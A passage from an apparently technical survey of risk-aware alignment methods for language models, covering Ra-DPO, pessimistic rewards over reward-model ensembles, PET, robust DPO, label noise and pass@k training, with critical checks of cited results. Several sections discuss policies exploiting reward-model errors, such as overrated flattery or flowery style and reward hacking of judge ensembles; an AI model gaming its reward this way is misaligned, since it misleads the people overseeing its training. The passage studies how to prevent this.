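On IMDb film reviews, with GPT-2 Large as the base model, Ra-DPO1 matched or exceeded TDPO's reward accuracy and drifted less. Further experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with $c$ between 0.3 and 0.9. With both CVaR and the entropic measure, Ra-DPO2 almost always had higher reward accuracy and less drift than TDPO2, the corresponding version of TDPO. The reduction in drift was largest for small values of $c$.

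The reward accuracies in these comparisons were only about 53% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1.4-billion-parameter experiment with three random seeds, Ra-DPO2's accuracy was comparable to TDPO2's, with less variation and consistently low drift. The evidence for reduced drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for improved accuracy, but the loss penalises drift directly. A developer can also reduce drift in ordinary DPO by raising $\beta$, so lower drift is valuable only if it improves the model's answers.

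AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers, tests this more directly. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Uncorrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| TDPO1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| TDPO2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Offline PPO | 51.9 | 52.1 |
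| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about the opponent. They name a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project in their description of the set-up and in the caption of a chart of the same comparison, but a version of GPT-4 in the table's caption and the discussion of the results. The opponent was almost certainly the OpenAssistant model, because small Pythia models could hardly win half of their comparisons against GPT-4. The GPT-4 version is AlpacaEval's usual opponent, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of only 18.9% on that benchmark for Llama-3 8B Instruct after KTO.

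The uncorrected win rates, which have reported uncertainties of 1.6 to 1.9 points, are too close to separate the methods, and Ra-DPO2's is slightly below TDPO2's. After the correction for length, where the uncertainties are at most 0.6 points, Ra-DPO2 leads DPO by 11 points, but TDPO2, which has no risk measure, also leads DPO by 7.5. The risk measure adds 3.5 points in the second version and 0.9 in the first. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the base model, risk level or value of $c$ used for this table, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage holds at other settings.

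The same table includes a 2025 comparison of KTO with newer methods. KTO beats DPO by 5.5 points after the length correction but finishes behind both token-level methods. Its lead over DPO may be partly due to the learning rate, which was $5\times10^{-6}$ for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend this rate for KTO but give a DPO default ten times lower for models with 8 billion parameters. They also find that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate.

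### Applying the risk measure to harm

To reduce rare harm, a method needs a signal that measures harm. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining their approach with methods that treat helpfulness and safety separately. One such method, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), maximises reward subject to a safety constraint and can use DPO for each step.

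The idea follows from the closed form of the optimal policy. A constraint on average safety acts like adding the safety score $s$ to the reward with some weight $w$, and the optimal policy then splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]\,e^{w\,s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor in brackets is, up to rescaling, the policy trained on helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train on helpfulness first, then use that policy as the reference policy for training on safety, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta/w$.

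A constraint on average safety lets very safe responses make up for dangerous ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Replacing the average with CVaR would address this, but the split into two factors would be less simple because the exponent would contain the transformed safety score, which depends on how safe the final policy's own responses are.

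*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, 2025) presents Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), which brings nested risk measures to this setting. RSA formulates safety training as a token-level constrained problem and derives its stepwise updates from the nested measure. It aims to limit the shift away from a reference policy and to suppress rare but severe harmful responses. Zhang reports high helpfulness, strong safety and a significant reduction in such responses.

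The two aims can conflict, as the example of the dangerous dose shows, because a policy that stays close to its reference policy also keeps that policy's rare harmful answers. A fair test of RSA would sample many responses per prompt and compare the worst ones with the worst from ordinary stepwise alignment, with both policies at the same distance from the reference policy. A lower average rate of harm would not be enough to show that the nested measure helped, since training on average safety also lowers that rate.

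DVPO, another recent method, learns a distribution of values at each token, which describes how well or badly a partly written response may turn out. A risk measure applied to this distribution would concern future reward instead of drift, and would protect against harm only if harmful responses receive low rewards. Learning the distribution also requires a reward signal, which DPO was designed to do without.

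## Risk over reward-model error, annotators and prompts

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can give the same response very different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models' scores for a correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Even a policy that always gives this answer carries a risk, because the answer's true reward is unknown. The ten scores give a rough distribution $p(r\mid x,y)$ over that reward, which must be summarised as one number for training.

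The standard objective is linear in the reward, so the mean of the reward distribution would be enough if that distribution were accurate. In practice the mean has errors, which training tends to exploit. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three options whose reward estimates differ in how noisy they are. A policy trained on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than a random choice. Accounting for the noise in each estimate reduced that chance to 0.15%.

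### A pessimistic effective reward

Hahami and colleagues choose the number by imagining an adversary who can replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution of scores, $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

This is the dual form of the entropic risk measure with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, applied to the possible scores of one response instead of the scores of many responses. The adversary's best choice is therefore $p$ reweighted by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which leaves

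$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This effective reward $\tilde r$ replaces $r$ in the standard objective, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,/\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Each candidate score $r$ implies a multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ for the reference probability. Training on the mean score amounts to using the geometric mean of these multipliers, while training on $\tilde r$ amounts to using their harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the scores differ.

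Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian treatment of the same problem. It uses the arithmetic mean of the multipliers, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. Pessimism therefore needs a justification beyond probability theory, which is the expectation that training will exploit errors in the scores.

In the formula, a single $\beta$ sets both the KL penalty on the policy and the adversary's freedom. Hahami and colleagues tie the two for simplicity and note that they could differ. With a single $\beta$, a developer who weakens the KL penalty also makes the effective reward more pessimistic.

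### Ensemble rules as special cases

Developers who train several reward models usually combine their scores in one of three ways. They take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Expanding $\tilde r$ in powers of $1/\beta$ shows how the rules are related:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ is their third central moment, which is negative if the scores have a long lower tail. As $\beta$ grows, every term but the mean vanishes. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score. Stopping after the second term gives the variance-penalised rule with a multiple of $1/(2\beta)$, and this is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

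For example, suppose five reward models score two responses. The steady response gets 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 2.5, and the disputed response gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. Both have a mean score of 2, but their variances are 0.1 and 4.

| Rule | Steady response | Disputed response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Effective reward, $\beta=10$ | 1.995 | 1.78 |
| Effective reward, $\beta=1$ | 1.95 | −0.42 |
| Effective reward, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.66 | −1.84 |
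| Lowest score | 1.5 | −2 |
| Variance penalty, $\beta=10$ | 1.995 | 1.80 |
| Variance penalty, $\beta=1$ | 1.95 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.5 | −18 |

If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, training on the mean reward leaves them equally likely, while training on the effective reward at $\beta=1$ makes the steady response almost 11 times as likely as the disputed one.

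With a single low score, the variance penalty is too small at $\beta=1$, because it omits the long lower tail. It is too large at $\beta=0.1$, where it gives the disputed response −18 although no reward model scored it below −2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

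When the ensemble is small, the exact formula gives too high a value on average, because the sample may contain no low scores. If one in five of the reward models that a developer might train would give a response a low score, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing no such model.

### Three ways to train on uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues keep the mean score and use the variance $\sigma^2$ to scale the KL penalty. Standard PPO in their experiments maximises the sum of $r - \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over sampled responses, and the variance-aware version maximises the sum of $r - \sigma^2\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The policy can then move further from the reference policy on responses that the reward models score similarly, and must stay closer to it on the others.

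Their formula for the resulting optimal policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$ up to rescaling, contains a mistake. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)+\nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1,$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Because $\sigma^2$ differs between responses, $\nu$ does not cancel when one rescales. Take two responses with equal estimated rewards, equal reference probabilities, variances of 1 and 4, and $\beta=1$. The correct solution gives the more certain response 74% of the time. The published formula gives it 82% of the time if both rewards are 2 and 18% if both are −2, so the answer would depend on the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards. The experiments optimise the objective directly and don't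 need the formula.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. They paired GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models and tested the policies with a separate, larger reward model. Average reward did not differ significantly between standard PPO (0.31) and the variance-aware version (0.34), but the variance across runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The table gives the share of trained policies that did worse than the reference policy.

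| Language model | Source of rewards | Standard PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

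Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven differences are significant. But with 80 runs per method, a standard one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.19 for 48% against 41% and 0.24 for 29% against 24%, so chance could easily explain the three smallest differences.

The GPT-2 result is also the only one that bears on reward-model error. In the other six comparisons, a prompted language model gave each response an interval of scores, training used random draws from the interval, and the test used its midpoint. These comparisons therefore test robustness to random noise around a value that is correct by definition. The strength of the penalty is another complication. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as in standard PPO, and a strong penalty makes runs more alike whether or not it varies with the uncertainty. A comparison at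 equal KL divergence would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of varying it with the uncertainty.

A reward model can also output its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a normal distribution of scores and learns from ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the two responses' distributions. When the model's ranking of a pair contradicts the label, a larger variance moves the predicted probability towards one half and reduces the loss, so uncertainty grows on such pairs.

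Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on dialogue prompts and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. They report figures for the best point in each run.

| Reward | Best win rate (%) | Training step of the best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single standard reward model | 49.1 | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0 | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 50.3 | 896 |
| Mean of five with variance penalty | 47.8 | 896 |
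| Probabilistic model with uncertainty penalty | 54.7 | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline that sets in when a policy exploits its reward model, but they hardly raised the peak. The probabilistic model delayed the decline and raised the peak. It is less clear that pessimism caused these improvements, because the penalty is proportional to the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of other recent responses, not to the variance. Sun and colleagues found that penalising the standard deviation instead worked less well.

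Overlap depends on the scores as well as on the uncertainty. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal and 0.14 if their means are 4 apart. With Sun and colleagues' penalty weight of 10, a response that scores 4 above a pool of similar responses receives a penalty of 1.4 instead of 10. A badly overrated response could therefore avoid most of the penalty. The pool also mixes responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary constants in their rewards affect the overlap.

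Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, looks for a reward model $r$ that solves

$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the ordinary loss on the preference data, and $\beta$ here is the weight on that loss. The policy $\pi$ samples $n$ responses and keeps the one that some reward model scores highest. Choosing with $r$ itself obviously gives the highest score under $r$, so no separate training is needed to solve the inner problem. At each step, PET samples 64 responses, takes the current model's favourite, and lowers its score relative to a reference response. The preference loss stops the model from lowering scores that the data support.

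Xu, Kang and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A larger language model judged how often the models' summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model used in PPO | Win rate with KL penalty (%) | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

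Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with the penalty, so on this task PET mainly offers another way to prevent exploitation. The gain was larger on film reviews, where the same model was used to label the training data and to score the results. PET's reviews had a 98.3% likelihood of positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO and 95.0% for DPO.

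### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose all five reward models overrate flattery by 3 points. The mean, the lowest score and the effective reward each rise by 3, while the variance stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal such an error, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged.

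Shared errors also limit how much an ensemble can help. If each of $J$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

At $\rho=0.5$, five models reduce the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, and adding more cannot reduce it below $0.5\sigma^2$. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

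Let $v$ measure the spread of the error that remains after averaging the judges' scores. If a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Raising $K$ from 4 to 64 increases this bound by 73%. Disagreement among the judges does not reveal this overstatement, because it measures only the errors they do not share.

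Afrin and Shihab tested six rules for combining judges' scores on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each rule picked one. On 120 test problems, the plain mean of five judges picked a correct solution 10.0% of the time, taking the lowest score and the variance-penalised mean each did so 10.8% of the time, and the best single judge 7.5%. No rule differed reliably from the plain mean. Panels of five still beat single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

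A perfect selector would have succeeded on about 37% of the problems, so most of the shortfall came from errors that none of the rules corrected. The test was hard and narrow, because only 3% of the sampled solutions were correct.

To detect shared errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, which another learned judge may not provide. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges out of their ensembles and found that the two had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts, where developers depend most on learned judges, the correlation was −0.21, so the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

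### Risk in preference games

Annotators can disagree even if every score is measured perfectly. Game-based training replaces the reward with the probability $P(y\succ y'')$ that an annotator prefers response $y$ to an opponent's response $y''$. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win rate of each response against an opponent $\mu$ with a risk-adjusted one:

$$(\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{R}}\,\mu)_y = \mathcal{R}\big[P(y\succ y'')\big], \qquad y''\sim\mu.$$

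With a KL penalty, the policy that is its own best opponent satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{R}}\,\pi^*)_y}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose response A beats every opposing response 55% of the time. Response B beats three-quarters of them 70% of the time and the remaining quarter 10% of the time. Both have an average win rate of 55%, but if $\mathcal{R}$ is CVaR at 0.25, A is worth 0.55 and B 0.10. Against this opponent at $\beta=0.5$, the adjustment multiplies the odds of A relative to B by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5.

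This example cannot arise under the Bradley-Terry model, where the response with the higher reward has the higher win rate against every opponent. Any $\mathcal{R}$ that is monotone in win rates therefore ranks the responses in the same order. Opponent risk can change how strongly training favours the better response, but not which response ranks higher. The order can change only if preferences contain cycles or other patterns that a single reward cannot represent.

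Annotator risk has a more direct use. Horwitz and colleagues let the win rate depend on the annotator group $w$ and apply a second risk measure across groups:

$$\mathcal{R}_{w}\Big[\mathcal{R}_{y''\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y''\mid w)\big]\Big].$$

If half of the annotators choose a response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, its CVaR across groups at $\alpha=0.5$ is 0.1. A response that both groups choose 50% of the time gets 0.5. To calculate this, the data must record which group made each comparison. A group that makes up 5% of annotators has little influence at $\alpha=0.5$, because it fills only a tenth of the tail.

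Their loss also allows risk aversion over prompts and sampled pairs, which does not change the target policy. That result assumes the policy can match the target on every prompt. A network that shares parameters across prompts may be unable to do so, and extra weight on the worst prompts then affects which prompts have the remaining errors. Win rates, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, mean the same thing on every prompt. But a policy playing against itself has an average win rate of exactly one half on each prompt, so this average does not reveal prompts on which all its answers are harmful.

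Risk aversion could have greatly increased the compute needed for training. In the ordinary game, the two players' payoffs add up to 1, which allows one policy to play against itself. With a risk measure, the players' overall values no longer add up to 1, because the measure penalises different outcomes for each player. Horwitz and colleagues show that, since $\mathcal{R}(1-X) = 1+\mathcal{R}(-X)$, the two players' adjusted payoffs for the same response differ only by a constant. This constant does not affect the optimal policy, so developers still need to train only one model.

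The printed definition of the risk measures contradicts itself. It requires that a higher payoff never receive a higher value, but also that adding a constant to the payoff raise the value by that constant. The step that makes self-play possible uses only the second requirement, so it still holds if the sign in the first is reversed.

The guarantee of fast convergence is conditional, because the rate depends on $\beta - 2\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is Horwitz and colleagues' measure of how far the risk adjustment disturbs the game and is zero for the mean. Stronger risk aversion may therefore require a stronger KL penalty $\beta$.

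### What it costs to estimate a risk-adjusted win rate

In practice one estimates $\mathcal{R}$ from $m$ sampled opposing responses, and the estimate is usually biased. For response B, the entropic measure with $\lambda=5$ is 0.35, but inserting B's win rates against four sampled responses into the formula gives 0.42 on average. About 32% of such samples contain none of the responses that easily beat B, so B appears to have no weakness.

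For larger samples the entropic bias is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{-\lambda P}\big)}{2\lambda m\,\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda P}]\big)^2}.$$

More training steps do not remove the bias, because it is present in every step's estimate. Horwitz and colleagues estimate the bias from the samples already drawn, keep a running average of it and subtract that average from the update. The average changes faster than the policy, so it can follow the bias during training. The remaining bias shrinks as $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$.

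In a small simulated game with 15 samples per update, the correction reduced the final squared error from about $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. Above roughly 150 samples it no longer helped, because random variation was larger than the bias. Horwitz and colleagues say typical batches for language models contain between tens and the low hundreds of samples, so the correction should often be worthwhile.

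CVaR has less trouble with bias. Written as the best value over a threshold $c$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P) = \max_c\Big\{c-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-P,0)\big]\Big\},$$

it involves only an ordinary average once $c$ is fixed, and a sample estimates that average without bias. The difficulty, as with the CVaR gradient, is variance. Suppose a response normally wins half its comparisons but always loses to a fraction $\alpha/2$ of opposing responses. Its CVaR at level $\alpha$ is 0.25 for any small $\alpha$. With the correct threshold, estimating this value to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 120 samples at $\alpha=0.1$ and about 1,240 at $\alpha=0.01$.

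In experiments with language models, Horwitz and colleagues report that risk adjustment consistently improved safety win rates, including on categories of harm held out of training, with no statistically significant loss in preference win rate. They describe this as robustness without a performance tax, but there could still be a small loss that the experiments could not detect.

### Distributionally robust DPO

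Preferences can also change between training and use. Annotators from one country may have supplied the data for a model that people elsewhere will use. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues therefore minimise the DPO loss under the worst data distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,\,P_{\mathrm{train}})\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

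where $z$ is a labelled pair and $\ell$ is its DPO loss. They measure distance either by KL divergence or by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other.

With KL divergence, the adversary is the one from the effective reward, but it now chooses among preference pairs instead of scores. It multiplies the weight of each pair by $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is smaller for a larger radius $\rho$. If $m$ is the DPO margin, then $\ell=-\log\sigma(m)$ and the ordinary gradient weight is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. At $\tau=1$ the robust weight is

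$$e^{\ell}\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(m)} = e^{-m}.$$

The table shows these weights relative to the weight of a pair with zero margin. The last column uses $\tau=-1$, which replaces the adversary's choice of data with the most favourable one.

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Robust, $\tau=1$ | Reversed, $\tau=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.99 | 148 | 0.027 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 7.4 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
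| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.027 |

KL reweighting can only change the weights of pairs already in the dataset, so if no annotator shares a future user's preferences, it cannot add them. A Wasserstein adversary can move probability to nearby pairs that nobody collected, but the protection then depends on how the distance between pairs is defined.

For log-linear policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ preference pairs. Halving the error at this rate takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

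They tested the method on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using one set of reward objectives to label the training pairs and different ones for evaluation. Ordinary DPO did worse when the training and evaluation objectives differed, and they report that both robust versions consistently outperformed it. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments simulate a change in preferences but not the mistakes of careless annotators.

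### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A large negative margin on a preference pair may mean that the policy has yet to learn an unusual but real preference, or that the label is wrong. Robust DPO gives both kinds of pair the same large weight.

Suppose everyone prefers the first response in a set of similar pairs, but 10% of the labels are accidentally reversed. Ordinary DPO settles at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, which matches the 90% preference in the labels. The robust loss at $\tau=1$ minimises $0.9e^{-m}+0.1e^{m}$ and settles at half that margin, a preference of 75%. The reversed version keeps raising the margin, as though all the labels agreed. This would be right here because the minority labels are errors, but not if they came from people with different needs.

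The reversed weights have the same shape as KTO's weights, which also fall off on both sides of a reference point. KTO therefore works best if the examples that fit worst are mostly noise, while robust DPO works best if they come from people who are underrepresented in the data.

If the rate of wrong labels $\varepsilon$ is known and errors are random, one can correct for them without guessing which labels are wrong. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues cite work by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) on this setting. A suitable correction replaces the DPO loss $\ell(m)$ with

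$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

A label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed otherwise, so the expected corrected loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\tilde\ell(m)+\varepsilon\tilde\ell(-m)$. The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, which leaves $\ell(m)$, the loss under clean labels.

Since $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, the corrected loss equals $\ell(m)-\varepsilon m/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The correction therefore gives every pair a constant extra push in the direction of its label, 0.125 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2 at $\varepsilon=0.4$. The drawback is that on a finite dataset the loss can fall without limit as margins grow, much as it did for KTO with a linear value function.

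Real labelling mistakes are often not random. If 40% of annotators miss a subtle error in a medical dose, the wrong labels are concentrated on the pairs where they do the most harm. Assuming a uniform error rate of 5% across the dataset would hardly correct for them. Finding such labels takes a second opinion from someone who knows the subject.

### Selecting responses at decoding

All these training methods fix how the policy handles disagreement in its parameters. *DARC* (2026) instead applies disagreement-aware selection at decoding, so the model needs no retraining. A simple selector of this kind samples several responses, scores each with several reward models or predicted annotator groups, and returns the one with the highest effective reward. A developer could use $\beta=1$ for a medical question and the plain mean for a poem. Given the steady and disputed responses above as candidates,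 $\beta=1$ would select the steady one, and the plain mean would leave them tied.

This flexibility requires several responses and several sets of scores for every request. Because the selector favours high scores, it can still exploit errors that all the scorers share. It can also only return responses that the policy samples. If every sampled response gives a dangerous dose, the selector returns the one whose scores differ least between scorers.

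## Training for the best of several attempts

A system that samples several responses and keeps the best one needs a different policy from a system that samples only one. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two policies. The steady policy has a mean reward and a best-of-2 reward of 6, while the erratic policy has a mean reward of 5 and a best-of-2 reward of 7.5. We get these values if the steady policy always scores 6 and the erratic policy scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Training on the mean favours the steady policy, but a user who gets the better of two responses should want the erratic one.

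Researchers call the best-of-$k$ reward pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1, and max@k for other rewards. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

Most of the evidence on such training comes from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, not from human preferences. Zhang, Gao and colleagues left out human-preference tasks because the results would depend on how well a learned reward matches the true one. They tested max@k, but with a reward that a program could compute. A wrong answer got 0, and a correct answer got 1 minus a length penalty of up to 0.5.

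With a learned reward model, training for the maximum can favour responses that are hard to score. Suppose every response to a prompt deserves a 5. The reward model scores plain responses correctly, but gives flowery ones 7 half the time and 3 the other half. If the policy can control its style but not which flowery responses are overrated, both styles score 5 on average, so training for the mean favours neither. The better of two flowery responses scores 6 on average, so max@2 training favours the flowery style, although users gain nothing from it. With eight draws, the apparent gain is almost 2 points. A program that checks final answers makes few such errors, so success with one in mathematics doesn't show that the same training is safe with a learned reward.

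### Right and wrong answers

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, every distortion measure equals $g(p)$, because the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ is $p$ for every level from 0 up to 1. Its gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho_g = g'(p)\,\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

The gradient of the mean is $\nabla_\theta\,p$, so on a single question every distortion measure moves the parameters in the same direction as the mean and only scales the step by $g'(p)$. A correct response has an advantage of $g'(p)(1-p)$ and a wrong one $-g'(p)\,p$. All wrong responses have the same reward, so no measure can penalise the worst of them more than the others.

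The factor matters when the policy trains on many questions, because it determines how much each question influences the shared parameters. The objective is then the average of $g(p(x))$ over questions $x$. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare training methods, including some whose $g$ is not a distortion function. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a factor of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when groups are large. MaxRL approximately maximises the average of $\log p$, which has a factor of $1/p$.

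For pass@k, $g(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$, so the factor is

$$g'(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

Here $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, the only case where a correct response makes a difference. Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe the fall in this factor as a saving in opportunity cost. If the policy succeeds half the time and gets ten attempts, all ten fail less than once in a thousand times, so reinforcing its correct answers further has little benefit.

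CVaR at level $\alpha$ has a factor of zero while $p$ is below $1-\alpha$, and $1/\alpha$ above that. At $\alpha=0.1$, a question has no effect on training until the policy answers it correctly more than 90% of the time, and then it has ten times the usual weight. A developer who applied CVaR to the responses to each question would therefore train the policy only on questions it already answers well.

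| Objective | Factor at $p=0.05$ | At $p=0.25$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@4 | 3.43 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Average of the top two of four | 1.99 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Entropic, $\lambda=-2$ | 2.42 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Average of $\log p$ | 20 | 4 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO with large groups | 4.59 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Worst-of-4 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 3.43 |
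| CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. Pass@4 gives almost no weight to a question that the policy answers correctly 95% of the time, while GRPO gives it as much weight as one answered correctly 5% of the time.

Parmas and colleagues' main objective for language models is the average reward of the top two of four draws, which belongs to a family they call Top-M@K. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this average is half the probability of at least one success plus half the probability of at least two, which gives a factor of $2(1-p)^2(1+2p)$. Because a second success also counts, the objective puts less weight than pass@4 on questions with success rates below 0.25 and more on those above. It suits a system that can use two good answers, or a developer who wants some protection against a selector that misses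 the best one.

### Credit for the right response

A simple way to train for pass@k is to sample $k$ responses and give all of them the highest reward in the group. Zhang, Gao and colleagues call the resulting problem hitchhiking, because wrong responses get credit for sharing a group with a correct one. With $k=8$ and a success rate of 0.05, a wrong response has a 30% chance of at least one correct companion, in which case training reinforces it as strongly as the correct response. The gradient estimate is still right on average, since a correct response always gets the credit and a wrong one only sometimes does, but averaging out the undeserved credit takes many groups.

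Their method, Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization (RSPO), gives credit only to correct responses. Suppose $c$ of the $n$ responses to a question are correct. Each correct response gets the weight

$$k\,\binom{n-c}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

The ratio is the share of sets of $k-1$ other responses that contain only failures, so it is an unbiased estimate of $(1-p)^{k-1}$. With 16 responses and $k=4$, the weight is 3.2 if two responses are correct and 0.49 if eight are. It is zero if 14 or more are correct, because fewer than three responses are then failures.

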